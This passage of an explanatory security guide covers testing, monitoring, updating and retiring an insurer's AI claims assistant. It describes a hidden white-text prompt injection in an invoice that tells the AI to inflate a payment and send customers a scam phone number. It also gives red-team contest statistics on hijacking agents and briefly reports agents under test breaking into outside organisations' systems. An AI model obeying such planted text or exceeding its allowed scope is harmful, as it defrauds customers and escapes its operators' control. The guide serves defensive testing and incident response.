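The test was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but they saw the same pattern in three of four setups. They think the tools kept rewording the same tricks. RL-Hammer could pass its own variety check by changing capital letters. The insurer should therefore group its test attacks by technique and report how many techniques it tried.

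Expert red teamers need to understand the business as well as the model. Someone who has worked in claims will think of an invoice for 499 euros sooner than a security specialist. In a 2026 Singapore challenge described by IMDA, more than 80 experts, including linguists, looked for data leaks in complete applications. The insurer should also give its red team the design documents, because the testers have only days to learn what real attackers have months to work out.

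The insurer can hire a specialist firm for an independent assessment. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, 17 organisations that deploy generative AI worked with 16 such firms. An assessor reading such a firm's report should ask who chose the scope and what they left out. For example, a report on the chat window would not cover the mailbox, where the insurer faces attackers.

### A contest with 464 attackers

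*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same results look much worse when counted differently. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. At least one attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 13 of 37 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The insurer should use this higher figure, because a payment to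 a fraudster costs 500 euros even if the assistant mentions it.

Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so their task was easier than a claimant's would be. The models are also no longer current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. It relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

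### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently had a probability *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound, so 3,000 attempts without a success would lower it to 0.1 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual margin-of-error formula gives zero when there are no successes, which wrongly suggests certainty. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

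A 1 per cent chance per attempt is a lot for an attacker who can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose the insurer considers success rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent equally likely. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean attempts would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result would reduce it only to about 44 per cent.

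Testers can learn more from better attacks than from extra ones. In another of Kaur's examples, a skilled campaign has a 90 per cent chance of breaking a weak application and a 10 per cent chance of breaking a strong one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the application is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. Testers would need about 4,400 failed attempts to get the same evidence from fixed prompts that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a weak application and a 0.05 per cent chance of breaking a strong one.

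These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but testers' attempts often aren't. If the 300 attacks are ten rewordings each of 30 techniques, and all the rewordings of a technique succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent. *ZeroGate* (2026) reports no wrong approvals in 1,360 tests of a system that controls agents, which gives an upper bound of 0.28 per cent. It cautions that test cases written by its developers are not an independent sample of real attacks.

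Real attackers also learn from each attempt, so the chance of success changes from one to the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which participants got immediate feedback and used it to refine their attacks. In the later contest, successes against several models rose sharply after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found strategies they could reuse. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. The 63 per cent figure therefore illustrates how risk accumulates, but it doesn't predict what a determined fraudster would achieve.

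### Why one run is not enough

A model's output is usually partly random, so the same malicious email can succeed once and fail the next time. When Gray Swan's researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An injection that works in one run out of five has an 80 per cent chance of failing a single test, but only an 11 per cent chance of failing ten in a row.

The insurer should run each attack several times, starting from an empty context each time, and record how often it does harm. This matters most after a fix, when a single run without harm may be luck. The insurer should also test a variety of attacks, because repeated runs of one injection show only how reliably that injection works.

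### Checking automated judges

Testers rarely have time to read thousands of results, so they often use a model to identify which attacks succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers from two older, small models. A person had labelled 48 of the answers as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of these and wrongly flagged 45 others, many of them refusals to help make bombs or weapons. Another judge missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6. The two judges also differed on which model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

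The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as a success. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent.

A judge can agree with people on most examples and still miss many successful attacks. The judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89 per cent of 600 examples but missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks. If 1 per cent of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every attack "failed" will be right 99 per cent of the time but miss every successful one.

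Judges can also overstate attack success, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found using 6,442 human-checked examples. In *SynChain* (2026), people checked 100 records of agents' actions without seeing the judge's verdicts. They disagreed with the judge on four, all of them false alarms by the judge. That judge assessed what an agent had done, which is probably easier than assessing whether a text is harmful.

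To check a judge, people have to label a sample of the attacks it called failures as well as those it called successes, without knowing its verdicts. Suppose the insurer's judge reports 20 successes in 2,000 attempts. People check all 20 and find that 15 are real. They then check 300 of the other 1,980 and find 3 successes that the judge missed. At that rate, it missed about 20 of the 1,980, so the true number of successes is about 35. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases, but it shows that the judge's count is not safe to use.

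The insurer can avoid most of this work by using ordinary code to check test results. The simulated bank's records show whether money moved, and a text search shows whether a test customer's details appeared in a draft. The insurer needs a judge only for questions such as whether a draft misleads the claimant.

### Isolating the tests

The tests should run on a copy of the application with invented customers, a simulated bank and passwords that work nowhere else. Otherwise, a successful test attack could pay out real money or leave a poisoned document in the live application's data.

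The attacking tool needs limits too, especially if it is an agent. In 2026, agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Meta's statement in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

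Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for partners that test models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The insurer's tests are less dangerous, but most of the advice still applies:

- Block the internet by default. Allow a connection only to the model provider, and keep the access key outside the test environment.
- Check the isolation before every run, for example by trying to reach an outside server.
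- Tell the agent which systems it may attack. Write the limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as claims that might be false ("you have no internet access").
- Make sure the task is possible, because an agent that gets stuck may look for a way round the limits.
- Monitor actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if the agent goes out of scope.

A simulated bank may accept a request that the real one would reject, or the reverse, so the insurer should also check the payment limits and the stop switch on the live system before launch, using an employee's account and a few euros.

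### The release decision

The insurer wants to start with a three-month trial of the redesigned assistant, with automatic payments capped at 2,000 euros in any 24 hours. Its release record contains these results:

| Risk | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a stranger | Replace the model that reads emails with a program that returns the most harmful values allowed | No payment to an account that isn't on the customer's record | Passed: none in 200 claims |
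| Repeated false claims | Submit claims from one customer until a control stops them | No more than one automatic payment a month | Passed: the second claim went to a handler |
| Disclosure of another customer's record | Try 300 different injections and search every context and draft for other customers' data | None found | Passed: none found |
| Misleading draft | Try 300 different injections, five runs each | 95% upper bound below 3 per cent of injections | Failed with 9 successes (bound about 5 per cent); passed after a fix with 2 successes among 300 new injections (about 2 per cent) |
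| Loss of usefulness | Process 500 old claims with invented names | At least 65 per cent completed without a handler, with no more than five wrong amounts | Passed: 68 per cent, with two wrong amounts |
| Failure to stop | Use the stop switch while 20 payments are waiting | No payment goes out | Passed: none went out |

The 300 test attempts that produced no disclosure are not enough by themselves to support the decision. If the true disclosure rate were 1 per cent and the insurer received 300 such attempts a year, it could expect three disclosures, each costing an estimated 400,000 euros. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent attempts with no disclosure. The decision therefore depends more on the search of the contexts, which confirmed that the drafting model never received another customer's record.

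An assessor should check that the insurer set the pass marks before the first results and is releasing the version it tested. The assessor should also ask to see the failed test of misleading drafts. A record with no failures may mean the tests were too easy, or that somebody deleted the bad results.

Some risks remain. A customer can still submit a false but plausible invoice, and a handler may overlook a misleading draft. Attackers can also spend longer looking for weaknesses than the ten days the red team had. If nobody noticed a problem during the 90-day trial, the cap would allow losses of up to 180,000 euros. The chief operating officer accepts these risks in writing, because she is responsible for the losses and has the authority to postpone the launch. The engineering lead shouldn't make this decision, since he would be judging his own work.

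The record also sets conditions for withdrawal. The insurer will stop automatic payments and drafts and return all claims to handlers if:

- a payment reaches an account that isn't on the customer's record
- a reply discloses another customer's details
- handlers find more than five drafts in a week that hidden instructions have altered
- the provider changes the model before the insurer has retested the assistant
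- the stop switch or the payment cap fails a check.

Any claims handler can use the stop switch, but only the chief operating officer can approve a restart, after seeing new test results.

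## Monitoring, updating and retiring the application

The insurer has promised to withdraw the assistant if hidden instructions alter more than five drafts in a week. It can count them only if it keeps records that link each draft to the email behind it. (The insurer's procedures and figures below are illustrative.)

### What to log

ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions but doesn't list what each record should contain. AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* is more specific, recommending records of every prompt, response and system action, along with the model version and user context. For the claims assistant, this could mean:

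| Record | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Claim number, sender and handler | Whose message led to this payment? |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, filter and code | Could today's version make the same mistake? |
| Retrieved sources | Identifier and hash of each passage | Did the model read a false rule? |
| Tool calls | Tool, exact inputs, account and result, including blocked calls | What did the assistant do, and what did it try to do? |
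| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed | Did the handler see the real amount? |
| Outputs | Form values, the draft and the reply that the handler sent | Did the handler correct the draft? |

The insurer should also log changes to its document stores. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording each document added, changed or deleted, with its source, the account responsible, the time and a hash. Without this record, the insurer could not tell which documents entered the store after an attack began.

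To test the logs, an assessor can pick one of last month's payments and ask an engineer who wasn't involved to rebuild the context the model read. If the application stored a hash of the original context, the hash of the rebuilt context should match it.

### Logs as a privacy risk

A complete log holds a second copy of the customers' bank details, photos and accident reports, often with weaker access rules than those of the claims system. If the insurer kept the full text for two years, the log would hold 960,000 messages.

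AWS recommends immutable records so that attackers can't alter them to hide what they did. But data protection law doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than it needs. The insurer can follow both the recommendation and the law by splitting the log into two parts. The first contains identifiers, versions, hashes and tool names. It is kept in storage that nobody can edit and expires after two years. The second contains prompts and drafts and expires after 90 days, which limits it to about 120,000 messages. Opening the second part requires two people and a written reason.

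The drawback is that an instruction in an old claim may take effect long after it arrived. Investigators would still find the original email in the claim file and could see which requests had used it, but drafts more than 90 days old would be gone.

Logs also contain text that attackers wrote. If the insurer uses a model to summarise them, that model should have no tools, and its summary shouldn't be able to close an alert.

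### Signals worth an alert

The Cloud Security Alliance points out that when an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data, the network sees only a normal, successful request. Software that looks for malware or stolen passwords may therefore miss it. The insurer needs alerts based on what the application is supposed to do:

| Signal | When to raise an alert | First response |
|---|---|---|
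| Probing | Three different messages from one sender trigger the injection filter in a week | Send that sender's claims to a handler |
| New destination | Any component tries to reach an address that isn't on the approved list | Block the connection and isolate the component |
| Unusual tool sequence | A payment request arrives without a policy check, or one claim opens two customers' records | Cancel the claim's token |
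| Sudden cost | The model bill passes 100 euros in a day, compared with about 67 normally | Find the messages responsible and stop them |
| Bait | Anything opens the record of an invented customer who has no claims | Use the stop switch |

OWASP recommends alerts for departures from the expected sequence of steps and for access to bait records. Sequence alerts suit the redesigned assistant, because its steps are fixed and any departure is suspicious. A research agent takes different steps every time, so these alerts would either go off constantly or miss a lot.

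The probing alert counts different messages because repeated false alarms on the same message are not independent. A claimant who sends the same oddly worded invoice three times could easily set off three false alarms. If the filter flags 1 per cent of honest messages, three independent false alarms in a row would be a one-in-a-million event.

### Responding to a malicious attachment

A handler copies text from a garage's repair invoice and finds a paragraph in white letters on a white background. The paragraph contains instructions for the AI to enter 480 euros instead of 320 and to ask the customer to confirm her bank details by calling a certain number. The customer may not know the paragraph is there.

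Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre judges severity by impact. It asks whether sensitive data got out, whether the assistant changed anything, whether the system is down, looping or running up costs, and whether the incident is still going on. Other invoices from the garage may be waiting in the mailbox, so the insurer should act at once:

1. Stop payments. The handler uses the stop switch, which cancels the assistant's tokens and holds any payments still in their one-hour wait. Handlers take over the claims and stop sending the assistant's drafts.
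2. Revoke credentials. Engineers replace any longer-lived keys that the attachment could have exposed, such as those for the vector store and the model provider.
3. Preserve evidence. They suspend automatic deletion, then copy the email, the attachment, the contexts, the index and the version records to read-only storage. Nobody should ask an AI assistant to summarise the attachment, because that would deliver the instruction again.
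4. Find others who received the content. A search for the file's hash finds only exact copies, in this case two. A search for the hidden wording finds 11 claims from 11 customers, the first of them nine days old. The insurer also lists every reply that contained the phone number.
5. Clean memory and indexes. Engineers remove the hidden text from the index of old claims, along with its embedding and anything a model derived from it, such as summaries, saved preferences and stored answers.
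6. Notify. The insurer warns the customers about the phone number the same day. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, it has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act is stricter about major IT incidents. The insurer has to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after discovering it.
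7. Retest. Testers run the 11 invoices and new variations through a copy of the application, several times each. The chief operating officer then decides whether to restart it.

If each of the 11 claims was overpaid by 160 euros, the direct loss would be 1,760 euros. Customers could lose far more through the phone number, so the insurer has to trace the replies as carefully as the payments.

A team can base its incident plan on published guidance. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes playbooks for prompt injection, memory injection and poisoned document stores. Each playbook covers detection, triage, containment and recovery, according to CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who know little about generative AI. The insurer still has to add its own details,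 such as who can reach the bank at night. ETSI requires organisations to test their incident plans as well as write them, so an assessor should ask when the last exercise took place and how long it took to stop payments.

### Why restoring the software may not end the attack

After a conventional break-in, a company can often recover by reinstalling clean software and changing its passwords. This attack is a piece of text in the mailbox and the index, not a change to the software, so a freshly installed assistant would read it again. The memory planted in CoSnitch also survived password changes.

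Backups may contain the text too. The first malicious invoice arrived nine days before anyone noticed, so yesterday's copy of the index also contains it. Restoring the index from ten days ago would remove the text, but also everything legitimate that has arrived since, including about 13,000 messages. After restoring it, engineers can use the log of document changes to add the later documents again, leaving out those that contain the hidden wording. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", and for this kind of application that has to include the data.

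Fixes are also harder to verify. Microsoft notes that incident responders are used to finding a defect in the code, patching it and showing that the same input no longer causes the problem. With a model, one clean run is weak evidence that a fix has worked. The insurer should prefer a fix that doesn't depend on the model. For example, code could turn each PDF into an image and read only the text that a person could see. That would remove white text on a white background, but not an instruction in small, visible print.

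### Changes that need fresh tests

ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version, with a new round of security tests, but doesn't define "major". Size is a poor guide, since one sentence in a prompt can affect every reply. The insurer should decide by what the change could affect:

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored, or misreads dates | Every attack test and the 500 old claims |
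| New system prompt | A request for friendlier replies leads to drafts that promise payment | Tests for misleading drafts, and the old claims |
| New tool | A refund function gives attackers another way to get money | Permission and attack tests, after updating the threat model |
| New data source | Online reviews of garages bring strangers' text into the context | Tests for poisoning, injection and access permissions |

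ETSI also recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts. An assessor can compare the log with the test dates. If the insurer changed its prompt on 4 May and last tested the assistant in April, handlers are using an untested version.

Operators have to tell users before they update a model. At the insurer, this notice gives handlers a reason to look more closely at drafts for the first few weeks after the update.

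### Pinning, staged release and rollback

The insurer pins the model by requesting a dated version, so it can choose when to change. It releases each new version in stages. After the tests, the new model runs in shadow mode, in which it processes real claims, but code compares its answers with the current model's and then discards them. Next, it handles 5 per cent of claims, and finally all of them.

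Shadow mode provides a lot of data without putting any money at risk. Suppose the current model enters a wrong amount in 0.4 per cent of claims, as it did in the release tests, and the new one does so in 1 per cent. In 500 claims, the insurer would expect two mistakes from the current model and five from the new one. But the new model would have about a 12 per cent chance of making two or fewer, in which case the insurer might think it was just as good. In 2,000 claims, the expected numbers are eight and 20, and the new model has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of making eight or fewer. At 10,000 claims a month, 2,000 claims take six days, and running both models adds about 400 euros.

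Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one causes problems. The insurer has to keep the old model version, prompt, filter settings and code together, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Rolling back doesn't recover payments that have already left the bank, so the payment cap should be lower during the first weeks after an update.

None of this helps once the provider has withdrawn the old model. Under its 2025 deprecation policy, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it would fail. If the insurer needs two weeks to adapt its prompts, two for tests, two for fixes and new tests, and three for a staged release, the change will take 63 days. That is longer than the minimum notice, even without a serious problem in testing.

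The insurer should therefore start testing a successor when it comes out instead of waiting for the notice. It should also check the current notice period for its own contract, since a cloud company that resells a model may set different dates. If the new model isn't ready before the old one stops working, the insurer should process claims by hand, because releasing an untested model would defeat the purpose of pinning.

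### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Careful testing delays updates, which is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers can already use. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) describes such a case in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, the PHP project fixed two critical flaws that could let someone without a login run code on a server.

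The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, with the first flaw, a request that used up its permitted memory at the wrong moment could make PHP leave some internal data half-finished, which it might later use as if it were complete. On one common type of server, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, so checks within the application couldn't have prevented it.

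A PHP developer saw the first signs of this problem in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly. On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began an audit as part of an OpenAI programme, and 12 days later it reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Whittaker credits AI with part of Calif's success. Attackers can use AI tools too, so the lack of a known exploit is now a weak reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

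Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Even a company that patched within an hour of the release therefore had to search its older logs for signs of a break-in.

The mass break-ins that many expected had not happened by the end of October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported widespread activity soon after the release, but much of it may have been unsuccessful. Whittaker credits the secrecy before the release and the difficulty of the attack, and thinks the internet was lucky. Still, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches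 Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

InfoQ describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm that it was installed. The insurer should be able to answer the first question in minutes from its bill of materials. For the rest, it needs a faster procedure for security patches that don't touch the model, prompts or tools. Engineers could check the payment limits, the stop switch and 20 ordinary claims, install the patch the same day and run the remaining tests afterwards. A faulty patch might force handlers to work without the assistant for a day, but that would be much less harmful than a stranger running code on its server.

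If a patch isn't available, the insurer can disconnect the affected part. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider isolating their internet-facing applications. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026), from France's CERT-FR, recommended isolating systems running versions that no longer received fixes, then moving them to a supported version. Old versions like these often run applications that nobody uses any more and that would have been safer to retire.

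### Retiring the assistant

Batzolis and colleagues found that only a few frameworks deal explicitly with retirement. ETSI's is one of them, but its short disposal provisions leave the order of the work to the organisation. If the insurer replaces its assistant after three years, it could proceed as follows:

1. Name an owner. The project team will move on to other work, so one person has to stay responsible until the last copy is gone.
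2. Make an inventory of copies. The bill of materials is a good start, but it probably leaves out test systems, developers' laptops, exported spreadsheets and the red team's files.
3. Settle legal retention. The data custodian and a lawyer decide what the insurer has to keep, why and until when. Claim files may have to stay for years, but the assistant's embeddings of them don't.
4. Revoke keys and tool access. The payment tool comes first. The insurer also has to cancel access at the other end, including the bank's authorisation, the provider's access key and the rule that forwards incoming mail. One account has to remain for deleting the data, and the owner closes it last.
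5. Delete or archive the contents. The insurer archives the system prompts, test results and action log for as long as a dispute could require them. It deletes the prompts and drafts in the content log, the embeddings, any memory and the fine-tuned weights, including compressed and merged copies.
6. Deal with backups and suppliers' copies. Removing one application from a shared backup may be impractical. The insurer can let the backups expire and keep a list of what to delete again if anyone restores one. Suppliers confirm their own deletion dates in writing.
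7. Keep control of public names. These include web domains, email addresses and accounts on model-sharing sites, where a stranger could take over an abandoned model name. Customers may go on sending invoices to an old address for years, and whoever registered the lapsed domain would receive them.
8. Verify and record. The owner tries the old keys, searches the remaining stores for a test customer's unique phrase and checks that the provider's bill has fallen to zero. The final record lists what the insurer deleted, what it kept and who checked.

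The last two steps may take longer than the project plan allows. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days and the insurer keeps backups for 90, the owner can't confirm that everything is gone until at least 90 days after the shutdown. An assessor should be suspicious of a certificate of complete deletion dated the day of the shutdown.

### Why a model doesn't forget a deleted record

Suppose a customer asks the insurer to erase her data, and one of her letters was among the 20,000 on which it fine-tuned a model. Deleting the letter from the training files doesn't change the model. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, which in simplified form look like this:

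new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to make the model better at predicting the current example. Training on her letter therefore slightly changes a great many weights, and the model doesn't store the letter in any single place. Each later step starts from weights that her letter has already affected, so subtracting her step afterwards wouldn't produce the same model as training without her letter.

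The reliable remedy is to fine-tune the original model again without the letter. This is feasible for the insurer, which has only 20,000 examples. A provider is unlikely to retrain a large model from scratch for one person, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge with a little extra training.

Tests suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83 per cent after compression to 4-bit precision. One explanation is that unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding them during compression undoes the change. An insurer that tested the full model and then deployed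 a compressed copy could restore the customer's details without noticing.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to recover forgotten facts by retraining models on other facts from the same set. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy even though the retraining examples didn't reveal the answers to the test questions, so the information must still have been in the weights.

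Later work is more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had undergone unlearning. On small artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. However, the method needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computation of full retraining, which would be a lot for one customer's request.

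The insurer should therefore repeat the fine-tuning without the customer's letter and delete the old weights. An assessor can check the record of the new training run to confirm that the letter is not in its list of files. Prompting the model about the customer is a much weaker test, because her bank details may still be encoded in the weights even if the model's answers don't reveal them.
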